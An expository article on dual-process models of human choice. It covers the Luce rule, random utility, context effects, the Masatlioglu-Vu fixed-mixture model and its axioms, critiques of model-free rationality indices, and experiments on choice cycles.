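# Dual-process models of choice: combining an intuitive and a deliberate system in one choice rule

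## Choice by weight, choice by preference, and the patterns to be explained

Dual-process models of choice are mathematical models of how a person picks one option from several. Each combines a fast way of choosing, which depends on how attractive, familiar or salient the options are, with a slow one, in which the person compares the options and takes the one he or she prefers. The idea of two ways of choosing comes from psychology. Economists and mathematical psychologists have expressed it in terms of choice probabilities and added conditions that separate consistent from inconsistent choice.

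### Two kinds of thinking

Dual-process theorists in psychology hold that a task sets off two kinds of mental processing, roughly intuition and reflection, and that both contribute to what a person does. Researchers contrast them as fast and slow, parallel and serial, automatic and controlled, and associative and rule-based. Evans and Stanovich, two of the theory's main defenders, argue in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) that most of these contrasts are typical of the two kinds but don't define them. They define reflection as processing that needs working memory (the small store in which people hold and manipulate information) and supports hypothetical thinking. Intuition runs on its own and doesn't need working memory. They also discourage the popular labels "System 1" and "System 2", because intuition consists of many processes. Choice models usually have one of each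 anyway, an *intuitive system* (System 1) and a *deliberate system* (System 2).

Theorists disagree about how intuition and deliberation interact. On the *parallel-competitive* account, which Evans and Stanovich associate with the psychologist Steven Sloman, both kinds of processing start together and the person resolves any conflict between them. On the *default-interventionist* account, which Evans and Stanovich share with Daniel Kahneman, intuition quickly produces a default answer, and deliberation may then intervene to change it. On the parallel account, a shopper choosing between two laptops would feel drawn to one while already working out which is the better buy, whereas on the interventionist account she would feel drawn to one first and might then check whether it is the better buy.

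Neither the interventionist nor the parallel account explains well how people switch between intuition and deliberation. De Neys (2023) argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that the usual interventionist account is circular, because a person must already have deliberated to notice that an intuition conflicts with what deliberation would conclude. The parallel account avoids this circularity, but it implies that people spend effort deliberating on every trivial question. Intuition would also have to either wait for the slow answer, and so stop being fast, or go ahead without it and leave the conflict undetected.

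De Neys also doubts that certain answers come only from deliberation. In two-response experiments, participants first answer a problem under time pressure or while holding something else in memory, then answer it again without these constraints. Most of those who end with the supposedly deliberate answer had already given it the first time. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, which De Neys cites, obstacles to deliberation lowered accuracy on classic reasoning problems only from 62 to 52 percent. Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, accept the two systems as a rule of thumb but deny that they describe behaviour accurately.

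A recent experiment adds to this doubt. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people make 60 choices between two stocks using four experts' predictions. They told one group to decide spontaneously and as fast as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. The deliberating group took longer and came closer to the statistically correct answers. Yet a single model, in which evidence and options reinforce or inhibit one another until the network settles, best fit most participants in both groups, and the instruction to deliberate did not move people toward step-by-step rules. The experiment used only one task, with all the information on the screen, so it does not settle the matter.

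I think the damage to choice models is limited if we separate what a model assumes from what its labels suggest. The algebra describes how often people choose each option, and it could be right even if a single mental process lay behind both systems. But the experiments do undercut the habit of reading a model's "probability of deliberating" as the share of choices that people thought long and hard about.

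### Choosing by weight

A *menu* is the set of options on offer in one choice. The probability that a person chooses x from menu S is p(x, S), and these probabilities add up to 1 across the menu. Researchers estimate them by offering one person the same menu many times, or by measuring the share of a population that chooses each option.

Choice models use probabilities because people do not always make the same choice when they face the same options again. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews experiments in which participants who saw the same pair of gambles twice chose differently about a quarter of the time. In one study with five sessions, only one of 53 participants made identical choices throughout the last three sessions.

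The simplest rule for random choice comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Under the *Luce rule*, each option has a positive weight w, and a person chooses it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the menu:

p(x, S) = w(x) / (sum of w(y) over all y in S).

Give x, y and z the weights 5, 3 and 2. The rule then fixes every choice probability:

| Menu | x | y | z |
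|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| {x, y} | 0.625 | 0.375 | – |
| {x, z} | 0.714 | – | 0.286 |
| {y, z} | – | 0.600 | 0.400 |

The odds of x against y are 5 to 3 whether or not z is on the menu. In general, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu, because the total weight of the menu cancels when one divides p(x, S) by p(y, S). This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). It implies that a new option reduces the probability of every existing option by the same proportion. When z joins {x, y}, x falls from 0.625 to 0.5 and y from 0.375 to 0.3, so each loses a fifth of its probability.

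Rieskamp and colleagues mostly use the same name for a weaker condition, which concerns only the order of the probabilities. If people choose A over C at least as often as they choose B over C, the same should hold with D in place of C. Choices that violate this condition also violate the Luce rule. One of their examples is an experiment by Busemeyer with a low-risk gamble A and a high-risk gamble B, both worth zero on average. Participants chose A over a sure loss of one cent 75 percent of the time, and B over the same loss 56 percent of the time. They chose A over a sure gain of one cent 30 percent of the time, and B over the same gain 50 percent of the time. No pair of weights fits, because A would have to weigh more than B to explain the choices against the loss and less than B to explain the choices against the gain.

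### Choosing by preference

A strict preference ranks options without ties, and a person who follows one always chooses the top-ranked option on the menu. If x ranks above y and y above z, the person chooses x with probability 1 from any menu that contains it, and y with probability 1 from {y, z}. Adding an option changes the choice only if the new option outranks the old choice, and the person then chooses the new option with probability 1.

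Several conditions relax this all-or-nothing consistency by degrees.

*Regularity* is the condition that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. If a person chooses x from {x, y} 40 percent of the time, she may choose it from {x, y, z} at most 40 percent of the time. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) credits the condition to Block and Marschak (1960). The Luce rule satisfies regularity because a new option only increases the total weight. Choice by a strict preference also satisfies it.

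*Stochastic transitivity* is a probabilistic version of the idea that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. It comes in three grades. Suppose a person chooses x over y with probability 0.6 and y over z with probability 0.7. *Weak stochastic transitivity* then requires that she choose x over z with probability at least 0.5. The moderate grade requires at least 0.6, the smaller of the two given probabilities, and the strong grade at least 0.7, the larger. Some economists make the moderate grade slightly stricter. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), for example, requires the probability of x over z to exceed the smaller of the two unless all three are equal. The Luce rule satisfies even the strong grade. With the weights above, it gives probabilities of 0.625 for x over y, 0.6 for y over z and 0.714 for x over z.

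Real choices often violate strong stochastic transitivity. Rieskamp and colleagues describe three gambles with nearly equal expected value: A, a 29 percent chance of $3; B, a 5 percent chance of $17.50; and C, a 9 percent chance of $9.70. Participants chose A over B 59 percent of the time and B over C 72 percent, but A over C only 51 percent. This pattern violates the strong and moderate grades but satisfies the weak one. The usual explanation is that B and C have similar odds of winning, so the gap between their prizes stands out and B looks much better than C. In other studies they review, between 25 and 46 percent of triples violated the strong grade, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes that grade as very demanding and refuted by many experiments. Systematic violations of weak stochastic transitivity are much rarer, so Rieskamp and colleagues would keep the weak grade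 as a general bound on rational choice.

The last idea is the *random utility model*, in which a person draws a ranking at random from a distribution that does not depend on the menu and chooses the highest-ranked option available. *Stochastic Choice Theory* (Im, 2024) gives an example with three options, where xyz is the ranking that puts x first and z last. The rankings xyz, xzy and zxy each have probability 1/9, while yxz, yzx and zyx each have probability 2/9. When only x and y are available, the person chooses x with probability 3/9, because x ranks above y in the first three rankings. When all three options are available, she chooses x with probability 2/9, because only xyz and xzy put x first.

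Adding an alternative to a menu can only lower the probability of x or leave it unchanged, because any ranking that puts x on top of a large menu also puts x on top of every smaller menu that contains x. Every random utility model therefore satisfies regularity. It need not satisfy IIA. In Im's example, the odds of x against z are 4 to 5 when only those two are available and 2 to 3 when y is added. A strict preference is the special case in which one ranking has all the probability. The Luce rule is another special case, a result that Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, attribute to Block and Marschak.

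### The patterns

A *context effect* occurs when the other options on the menu change the choice between two options. The table gives an example of each main kind, and of the choice cycle, which involves only choices between pairs. The shares are illustrative percentages. Those for the buses are from Gul and colleagues, who adapt an example by the economist Gérard Debreu.

| Pattern | Shares before | Shares after | Conditions broken |
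|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction, relative | A 50, B 50 | A 42, B 48, decoy 10 | IIA |
| Attraction, strong | A 50, B 50 | A 38, B 57, decoy 5 | IIA and regularity |
| Compromise | cheap 52, middle 48 | cheap 30, middle 45, expensive 25 | IIA |
| Similarity | bus 60, train 40 | three buses 20 each, train 40 | IIA |
| Choice cycle | x 60 over y, y 60 over z, z 60 over x | – | all three grades of stochastic transitivity |

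The *attraction effect* occurs when a decoy that is clearly worse than one option (the target) raises the target's share relative to its competitor's. Suppose laptop A weighs 6 pounds and has a 15-inch screen, while laptop B weighs 3 pounds and has a 13-inch screen. The decoy has B's screen but weighs half a pound more than B. Nobody has a reason to prefer the decoy to B, but its presence makes B look good. In the relative version of the effect, B's share falls from 50 to 48 percent, so regularity holds, but the odds of B against A move from even to 8 to 7, so IIA fails. In the strong version, B's share rises from 50 to 57 percent, and regularity fails too. Huber, Payne and Puto reported effects of the strong kind in 1982. Rieskamp and colleagues reserve "attraction effect" for decoys that are much inferior to the target without being strictly dominated, and call the laptop case "asymmetric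 dominance". Other economists call both the attraction effect.

No random utility model can therefore produce strong attraction. Such a model can produce relative attraction, but only with peculiar rankings. To match the shares in the table, the 10 percent of customers who buy the decoy must all rank it above B, even though B has the same screen and weighs less. Customers who make up 8 of those 10 percentage points must also rank A above B, so that the decoy draws mainly on A's buyers.

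In the *compromise effect*, an option gains share relative to another when it becomes the middle one between two extremes. Simonson found it with cameras in 1989. In the table, the middle camera has a smaller share than the cheap one until an expensive model is added, and then its share is one and a half times the cheap one's. Regularity holds, since the middle camera's own share falls from 48 to 45 percent. A random utility model can again reproduce the shares, this time with 22 percent of customers ranking the expensive camera first, the cheap one second and the middle one last. If the effect were strong enough to raise the middle camera's share above 48 percent, no distribution of rankings could reproduce the shares.

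The *similarity effect* lowers an option's choice probability when a similar option is added. In a choice between one bus and a train, a traveller takes the bus 60 percent of the time. With three buses that differ only in colour, a traveller who does not care about colour still takes a bus 60 percent of the time, but each bus now gets 20 percent. The odds of any one bus against the train fall from 3:2 to 1:2. The Luce rule keeps these odds fixed, so the train's share would have to fall from 40 percent to 2/11, about 18 percent. Random utility can explain the pattern by giving 60 percent probability to rankings that place all the buses above the train and the rest to rankings that place the train first.

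A *choice cycle* is a pattern in pairwise choices where people mostly choose x over y, y over z, and z over x. It violates weak stochastic transitivity, and therefore the two stronger grades. It also rules out the Luce rule, since x would have to weigh more than y, y more than z, and z more than x. Random utility models can produce cycles. For example, if a person draws one of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy with equal probability, they choose x over y two times in three, and likewise y over z and z over x. But no ranking has x above y, y above z and z above x, so the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. A cycle at 60 percent each (total 1.8) is within this limit, but one at 70 percent each (total 2.1) is not.

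Such a steep cycle also violates regularity. Each option wins only 30 percent of choices against the rival that beats it, so under regularity it can win at most 30 percent when all three are available. The three shares would then total at most 90 percent, but they must total 100. Experimenters have found cycles under particular conditions, most famously Tversky in 1969 with gambles.

### Three decisions

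Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, identify three things a dual-process model of choice must specify: how the intuitive system chooses, how the deliberate system chooses, and how the two produce a single choice. The Luce rule is a natural candidate for intuition because its weights can represent salience or familiarity as well as value, and its randomness can represent lapses of attention. Modelers usually represent deliberation with a strict preference, though people who think hard may still make mistakes. There is no obvious default for combining the two systems. A model might select one system at random, add their valuations, find a compromise between them, or apply them in sequence.

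That third decision is important because neither a Luce rule nor a single strict preference can produce any pattern in the table on its own. Any pattern that a model combining the two produces must therefore come from how it combines them. A modeler could instead let the intuitive weights change freely from menu to menu. But then any set of positive choice probabilities would fit, because each option's weight on a menu could be set to its observed share, and no observation could count against the model.

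## A fixed chance of deliberating: how the model is built and what data reveal about it

Masatlioglu and Vu combine the two systems in the simplest way, by letting chance decide which one makes the choice. With probability α, the *cognitive weight*, the deliberate system decides and the person takes the option she ranks highest on the menu. With probability 1 − α, the intuitive system decides and she follows the Luce rule. They call the model Dual-System Thinking (DST), but *fixed mixture* is more descriptive because α is the same on every menu.

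If W is the total weight of menu S, the probability of choosing x is

p(x, S) = (1 − α) × w(x)/W + α, if x is the best option in S,

p(x, S) = (1 − α) × w(x)/W, if it is not.

The cognitive weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. The model approaches the Luce rule as this weight goes to 0, and choice by a strict preference as it goes to 1. The Luce weights are separate from the preference ranking, so a person can give a large Luce weight to an option she ranks last.

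Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 2, as in the earlier Luce example, the person ranks x above y and y above z, and α is 0.2. On the full menu, the intuitive system contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the probability of choosing x, and the deliberate system contributes 0.2.

| Menu | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| {x, y} | 0.700 | 0.300 | – |
| {x, z} | 0.771 | – | 0.229 |
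| {y, z} | – | 0.680 | 0.320 |

Masatlioglu and Vu intend α to cover both the parallel and the interventionist account of how the two systems interact, since it measures only how often deliberation prevails. The model therefore does not specify what makes a person start deliberating, although they also derive the formula by assuming that a person tries to keep the effort of choosing low.

### Reading the ranking from the odds

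We cannot infer a person's ranking from her choices from a single pair. Suppose she takes x from {x, y} 70 percent of the time. She may never deliberate and have weights of 7 for x and 3 for y. She may rank x first, deliberate 20 percent of the time and have weights of 5 and 3. Or she may rank y first, deliberate 10 percent of the time and have weights of 7 and 2.

A third option tells them apart. Let x be the best option on a menu and y any other. Dividing x's probability by y's gives the odds

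p(x, S)/p(y, S) = w(x)/w(y) + αW / ((1 − α)w(y)).

The term w(x)/w(y) is the Luce rule's constant odds. The other term comes from deliberation and grows with the total weight W. If a worse option z joins the menu, W rises by w(z), so the odds of x against y rise by αw(z)/((1 − α)w(y)). In the example they rise by 0.25 × 2/3, or one sixth, from 2.33 to 2.5. Adding z lowers the intuitive probabilities of x and y by the same proportion, but x keeps the whole 0.2 it gets from deliberation.

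Adding the best option, x, has a different effect. The deliberate system picks y from {y, z}, but it picks x once x is available, so only the intuitive system can then choose y or z. The odds of y against z fall to the ratio of their weights, which makes the worst option, z, more likely relative to the middle option, y.

These two facts are enough to recover the ranking of any three options. One looks at the odds within each pair and asks how they change when the remaining option joins:

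| Odds | In the pair | On the full menu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | 2.333 | 2.500 | + |
| y against z | 2.125 | 1.500 | − |
| z against x | 0.296 | 0.267 | − |

The best option is the one that gains on both of the others. Here x gains on y, and it also gains on z, because the odds of z against x fall. That leaves y and z. When x joins them, z gains on y, so z is the worst. Each of the six possible rankings has its own pattern of signs:

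| x against y | y against z | z against x | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | − | x, y, z |
| − | + | − | y, z, x |
| − | − | + | z, x, y |
| + | + | − | x, z, y |
| − | + | + | y, x, z |
| + | − | + | z, y, x |

The three changes in the odds cannot all be positive or all be negative. The best option comes first in one of the odds and second in another, so its gains against the other two options have opposite signs. Choice probabilities that produced three equal signs would refute the model, whatever the values of α and the weights. Under the Luce rule, all three changes are zero. With more than three options, the analyst applies the test to every triple and combines the results into one ranking.

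The method works perfectly with exact probabilities, but estimating them precisely enough takes a lot of data. In the example, the odds of z against x change only from 0.296 to 0.267, and only that change distinguishes the ranking x, y, z from its reverse. An experimenter would need roughly 5,000 choices from each of the two menus for the change to be twice its standard error. Masatlioglu and Vu therefore suggest estimating the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the α and weights that make the observed choices most probable, either for every possible ranking or for one plausible ranking picked in advance. This estimate also uses the sizes of the shares, not only the signs of three changes.

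### Recovering α and the weights

With the ranking in hand, α follows from the two options that are not the best. On {x, y, z} only the intuitive system ever picks y or z, so their shares of 0.24 and 0.16 are in proportion to their weights. If the intuitive system always decided, people would take z from {y, z} with probability 0.16/(0.24 + 0.16), or 40 percent. They actually take it 32 percent of the time. Since the deliberate system never picks z from this pair, the intuitive system must be deciding 0.32/0.40 = 80 percent of the time, and α is 0.2. In general,

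1 − α = p(z, {y, z}) × [p(y, {x, y, z}) + p(z, {x, y, z})] / p(z, {x, y, z}).

We can calculate the weights from choices in pairs that contain the worst option, z. For {y, z}, w(y)/w(z) = (1 − α)/p(z, {y, z}) − 1 = 0.8/0.32 − 1 = 1.5. The same calculation for {x, z} gives w(x)/w(z) = 2.5. The weights of x, y and z are therefore in the correct ratio, 5 to 3 to 2.

Masatlioglu and Vu prove that if a fixed mixture generated the choices, this solution is the only combination of cognitive weight, ranking and weights that fits them, apart from multiplying all the weights by the same number. Random utility models generally lack this uniqueness, because different distributions of rankings can produce the same choice probabilities. The fixed mixture is itself a random utility model, but a restrictive one.

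Uniqueness also makes the model useful for prediction. With ten options there are 45 pairs and 120 triples. An analyst who has observed choices from those 165 menus can work out the choice probabilities for the 848 larger menus.

### Five conditions that define the model

Masatlioglu and Vu use five axioms to determine whether a fixed mixture could have produced a given set of choice probabilities. Two of the axioms involve a *proportional gain*, which is the rise in one option's probability when another is removed from the menu, divided by the first option's new probability. When z is removed from {x, y, z}, for instance, y's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.30, a proportional gain of 0.06/0.30 = 0.2.

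| Axiom | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | People choose every option on a menu some of the time. | The smallest share is 0.16. |
| Rationality | The signs of the odds changes yield one complete ranking without cycles. | x, y, z |
| Strict regularity | Removing an option raises the probability of every option that remains. | Without z, y rises from 0.24 to 0.30. |
| Constant proportional gain | Among options that are not the best on the menu, the gain from a rival's removal is a fixed multiple of the rival's probability. | Without z, y gains 0.20 = 1.25 × 0.16. Without y, z gains 0.30 = 1.25 × 0.24. |
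| Gains add up to one | Remove each option in turn and record the gain of the worst option left. These gains total 1 on every menu of three or more. | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 |

The multiple in the fourth axiom is 1/(1 − α). It equals 1 under the Luce rule, and the further it rises above 1, the more often the person deliberates. The axiom leaves out the best option because part of that option's probability comes from deliberation, which does not depend on the weights.

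The fifth axiom holds because only the intuitive system ever picks the worst remaining option, with or without the rival. When the rival is removed, that option's gain therefore equals the rival's share of the total weight, and these shares add up to 1. Under any other ranking, the gains generally don't add up to 1. If one wrongly put z above y in the example, they would total about 1.15. Under the Luce rule the total is 1 for every ranking, and Masatlioglu and Vu prove that only the Luce rule has this property.

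Their main theorem is that choice probabilities fit a fixed mixture if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, provided the data include every pair and triple. A single violation therefore rules out the model for every α, ranking and set of weights. Strict regularity alone excludes the strong attraction effect. A further condition tests whether the two systems order the options in the same way. If the ranking is x, y, z, it requires people to choose x over z more often than they choose x over y or y over z. The example meets this condition, with probabilities of 0.771 against 0.700 and 0.680.

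The axioms concern exact probabilities, but observed frequencies contain sampling error and will almost never add up to exactly 1 as the fifth axiom requires. An experimenter therefore has to test whether the departures are larger than chance would produce.

### When the best option is the least popular

Masatlioglu and Vu use their method to warn against inferring welfare directly from popularity. Their example has four options, x, y, z and t, and the analyst observes choices from pairs and triples but not from the full menu. People choose x 40 percent of the time from any pair that contains it, y 60 percent of the time from any pair that contains it, and z 60 percent of the time against x or t. From {x, y, z} and from {x, z, t}, they choose x with probability 11/35 and each of the other two options with probability 12/35.

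So x comes last on every menu the analyst has seen, which suggests that x is the worst option and would also come last on the full menu.

The odds imply the opposite. Adding z to {x, y} raises the odds of x against y from 2/3 to 11/12. Adding x to {y, z} lowers the odds of y against z from 3/2 to 1, and adding y to {x, z} lowers the odds of z against x from 3/2 to 12/11. By the table of signs, the ranking is x, y, z. The same steps on {x, z, t} give x, z, t, and only the ranking x, y, z, t agrees with both.

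The remaining parameters follow as before. On {x, y, z}, y and z have equal shares, so they have equal weights, and the intuitive system would choose z from {y, z} half the time. People choose it 40 percent of the time, so the intuitive system decides in 80 percent of cases and α is 1/5. The weights are 1/10 for x and 3/10 for each of the others. The person ranks x first, but x is the least popular option because its intuitive weight is small.

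| Menu | Share of x | Share of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair with x | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Any triple with x | 0.314 | 0.343 |
| All four options | 0.280 | 0.240 |

On the full menu x becomes the most popular option. Each additional rival lowers the intuitive probability of every option already on the menu, while deliberation still adds 0.2 to the probability of x. With these numbers x overtakes its rivals once the menu's total weight exceeds 0.8, and the full menu weighs 1 while triples with x weigh only 0.7.

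The Luce rule does not allow such a reversal, because if x is less popular than y on one menu, it must be less popular on every menu that contains both. The two models therefore make different predictions, which an experimenter could test by offering all four options. Masatlioglu and Vu invented the numbers, so the example shows what could happen but not how often it does.

### A measure of rationality that needs no model

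Some economists measure rationality and welfare without assuming a model of how people choose. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose the *swaps index*. They score a ranking of the options by counting, for each choice, how many options on the menu rank above the chosen one, multiplying this count by how often the choice occurs, and adding up the results. The ranking with the smallest total is the *swaps preference*, which they treat as the best guide to the person's welfare, and its total is the index. An index of 0 means that one ranking explains every choice, and a higher index means less rational behaviour.

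Suppose a person follows one ranking of five options, except that in 1 percent of all her choices she faces the full menu and takes the worst option. Four options rank above it, so the index is 0.04. If she took the second-best option instead, the index would be 0.01. An older measure by Houtman and Maks is the smallest share of observations that one must discard to make the rest consistent, and it equals 0.01 in both cases.

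Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps preference matches a person's true preference if, for any two options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. This condition holds in models where people occasionally slip and pick at random, and in models that add an independent random error to each option's value. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that it can fail when people overlook options, because a good option that few people notice will rarely be chosen. Lu and Netzer extend the swaps index to consumers who divide a budget among goods, and find that a similar condition holds in some models of imperfect choice but not in others.

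The fixed mixture satisfies the condition whenever the two systems order the options in the same way. The swaps preference is then the deliberate ranking, and for given weights a larger α always means a lower index. When the systems disagree, both results can fail. Masatlioglu and Vu's example has the ranking x, y, z and weights of 0.25 for x, 0.05 for y and 0.70 for z. It compares two people who are identical except that one deliberates 55 percent of the time and the other 60 percent.

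With the ranking and weights fixed, a larger α raises the probability of choosing the best option, one of the best two, and so on down the ranking, on every menu. The person who deliberates more therefore chooses better by any reasonable measure. Her index is nevertheless higher, because the swaps in the table are counted against the swaps preference, which for both people is x, z, y and has y and z in the wrong order.

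| Menu | Share of occasions | Average swaps, α = 0.55 | Average swaps, α = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | 45% | 0.360 | 0.320 |
| {y, z} | 45% | 0.580 | 0.627 |
| {x, y} | 5% | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| {x, z} | 5% | 0.332 | 0.295 |
| Swaps index | | 0.4433 | 0.4441 |

The problem arises on the menu {y, z}, where the index counts a mistake whenever the more deliberate person thinks and chooses y, which she actually prefers. The index selects the wrong order because the intuitive system favours z so strongly on the full menu. At α = 0.60, the person chooses z from {x, y, z} 28 percent of the time and y only 2 percent, which slightly outweighs her tendency to choose y from {y, z}.

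The same example gives a much larger reversal than 0.0008 at other probabilities of deliberating. Someone who deliberated 1 percent of the time would have an index of 0.216, and someone who deliberated 80 percent of the time would have 0.224. The person who rarely deliberates looks more rational because she chooses the eye-catching z so regularly that the ranking z, x, y explains most of her choices.

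This suggests that the swaps index and α measure different things. The index measures how closely choices follow *some* ranking, and α measures how often a person consults her own. Masatlioglu and Vu also compare two people with cognitive weights of 0.95 and 0.90, and present the comparison as another case in which the index misleads, because it is lower for the person who deliberates less. But the two people also have different intuitive weights. The intuition of the person with α = 0.90 favours y, the better option, over z, so she chooses y from {y, z} 99 percent of the time, against 95 percent for the other person. Her lower index is reasonable, since how well a person chooses also depends on how good her intuition is.

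*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* proposes another model-free index, which has the same problem as swaps. It counts an option as acceptable if its share is at least a given fraction of the most popular option's share. The score is the proportion of all possible fractions for which the acceptable options fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. A person who picks completely at random gets the highest possible score, because her choices look like those of someone who is indifferent between all the options. So as a person slips into picking at random more often, her score first falls and then rises. Masatlioglu and Vu give an example in which a person who deliberates 55 percent of the time scores 0.52 and one who deliberates 40 percent of the time scores 0.57.

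### What the inference takes for granted

These reversals are evidence against model-free measures only if the fixed-mixture model is true. The model's uniqueness theorem assumes that a fixed mixture generated the choices, and it depends heavily on α being the same for every menu. Masatlioglu and Vu show that if α can differ from menu to menu, conflicting rankings may fit the same choices.

Even a perfect fit would not show that anyone deliberates. The shares in the four-option example could also come from a crowd of customers. Suppose one fifth of them rank the options x, y, z, t, and the others have various rankings in proportions that reproduce the Luce rule. This is possible because the Luce rule is a random utility model. Every customer always chooses her favourite, so nobody makes a mistake. On every menu, this crowd produces the same shares as one person who deliberates a fifth of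 the time. But x is the favourite of only 28 percent of the crowd, and it is not the best option for the rest. An analyst would have to follow individuals over repeated choices to tell the two cases apart.

Masatlioglu and Vu offer interpretations of the formula that don't involve two systems of thought. In one, the person has probability α of remembering her past experience with the options, and she chooses by weight when she doesn't remember it. In another, she has seen someone else's ranking and follows it with probability α. The analyst then recovers the recommender's ranking, in which x is best, rather than the person's own.

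An experimenter could test the deliberate reading by telling people to think for longer. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.5 in the four-option example, x's share of choices from each pair would rise from 40 to 62.5 percent. If the share stayed at 40 percent, that would suggest either that the instruction had not changed how people think or that x was not their deliberate favourite.

Even if x did gain, it would not follow that x is better for the person. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this inference in behavioural economics generally. They argue that economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly, implicitly picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They find this picture problematic both as psychology and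 as philosophy. The fixed mixture comes close to stating it as a formula, in which an error-free inner chooser decides a fixed fraction of the time. The model also assumes that this chooser has a complete ranking without ties, so the procedure would assign a definite preference even to a person who has never made up her mind between y and z.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends reconstructing preferences without the inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes, rather than procedural rationality, roughly the quality of her reasoning. Such a defence would support the recovered ranking only if the ranking fitted the person's other attitudes, such as what she endorses on reflection or regrets afterwards. Choice shares contain no evidence about that, however many menus they cover.

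## Choice cycles and substitution under a fixed chance of deliberating

The fixed mixture adds only a ranking and one constant probability to the Luce rule. It can produce choice cycles, which neither system produces alone, and it changes what happens when a near-copy of an existing option joins the menu. Both results come from the bonus α, which the best option on every menu receives whatever its weight.

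### How two consistent systems produce a cycle

Each system on its own satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but Masatlioglu and Vu show that mixing the two can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. In their example, a person ranks x above y and y above z, and deliberates a quarter of the time. Her intuitive weights are in the reverse order, with 1/6 for x, 1/3 for y and 1/2 for z.

| Choice | From the intuitive system | From the deliberate system | Total |
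|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| y over z | 3/4 × 2/5 = 3/10 | 1/4 | 11/20 |
| x over z | 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 | 1/4 | 7/16 |

She chooses x over y half the time and y over z 55 percent of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires her to choose x over z at least half the time, but she does so only 44 percent of the time. The violation does not depend on the tie between x and y. If x's weight rises from 0.167 to 0.18, she chooses x over y 51 percent of the time, y over z 55 percent and z over x 55 percent.

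By the formula, the better option in a pair wins a majority exactly when its weight is more than (1 − 2α) times the weight of the worse option. With α at 1/4, it needs more than half its rival's weight. Here x has exactly half the weight of y, y has two thirds the weight of z, and x has one third the weight of z. Deliberation is therefore enough to bring x level with y and to give y a majority over z, but not to give x a majority over z. This happens because the weight ratios multiply along the chain while α stays the same for every pair.

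A cycle also requires the two systems to disagree. It occurs only if w(x)/w(y) and w(y)/w(z) are each at least 1 − 2α while their product, w(x)/w(z), is below it. If either ratio were 1 or more, the product would be at least 1 − 2α, so both ratios must be below 1. Then y weighs more than x, and z more than y, so intuition ranks the three options in the reverse of the deliberate order. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that the mixture satisfies strong stochastic transitivity when the two systems agree. There is also no cycle if the person deliberates at least half the time, because the better option then wins every pair whatever the weights.

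### How strong a cycle can be

The cycles in these examples are weak, and the formula limits how strong they can be. This limit is calculated from the model and is not one of Masatlioglu and Vu's theorems.

A natural measure of a cycle's strength is the smallest of its three majorities. Suppose first that each step down the ranking multiplies the weight by the same factor, so that w(x)/w(y) = w(y)/w(z) = r. Then the person chooses x over y, and y over z, with probability

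1 − (1 − α)/(1 + r),

and she chooses z over x with probability (1 − α)/(1 + r²). More deliberation raises the first of these and lowers the second, so the smallest majority is largest when the two are equal. Setting them equal and eliminating α leaves

(1 + r)/(2 + r + r²).

This expression peaks at r = √2 − 1, about 0.414, where α is about 0.359 and all three majorities are (1 + 2√2)/7, or about 0.547. Unequal steps cannot raise this maximum, because for a given ratio of x's weight to z's, the majority for z over x is fixed, and raising the majority in one of the other two pairs lowers it in the other.

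The limit is even lower at other values of α. It is about 0.517 when the person deliberates 10 percent of the time, 0.539 at 25 percent and 0.533 at 45 percent. Random utility models in general allow cycles in which all three majorities are two thirds.

It takes roughly 450 choices from each pair for a majority of 54.7 percent to differ from an even split by two standard errors, and the classic experiments collected 20. Most of the cycles that such experiments can detect are therefore too strong for the model to explain.

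### What experiments on cycles have found

Nearly all later work starts from Tversky's 1969 experiment. He used five lotteries, a to e. The chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 for a to 11/24 for e, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. A person who ignores small differences in probability will take the larger prize when the chances of winning are close, but may switch to the better odds when they are far apart. She would then choose a over c, c over e, and e over a.

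*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's experiment. Eighteen students took a pretest, and Tversky kept the eight whose answers leaned toward this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other choices in between. After each session they played one of the lotteries they had chosen for real money. Tversky found significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity in five of the eight. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his statistical test, and with a corrected test they could confirm a violation in only one student. Using newer methods, Ranyard and colleagues find violations in three.

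Even a real violation of weak stochastic transitivity can come from someone whose preferences are always transitive, because random draws from transitive rankings can produce a cycle. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. They therefore test whether random draws from any mix of transitive rankings could have produced the data. With five or fewer options, this is possible exactly when the three choice probabilities around every cycle sum to at most 2.

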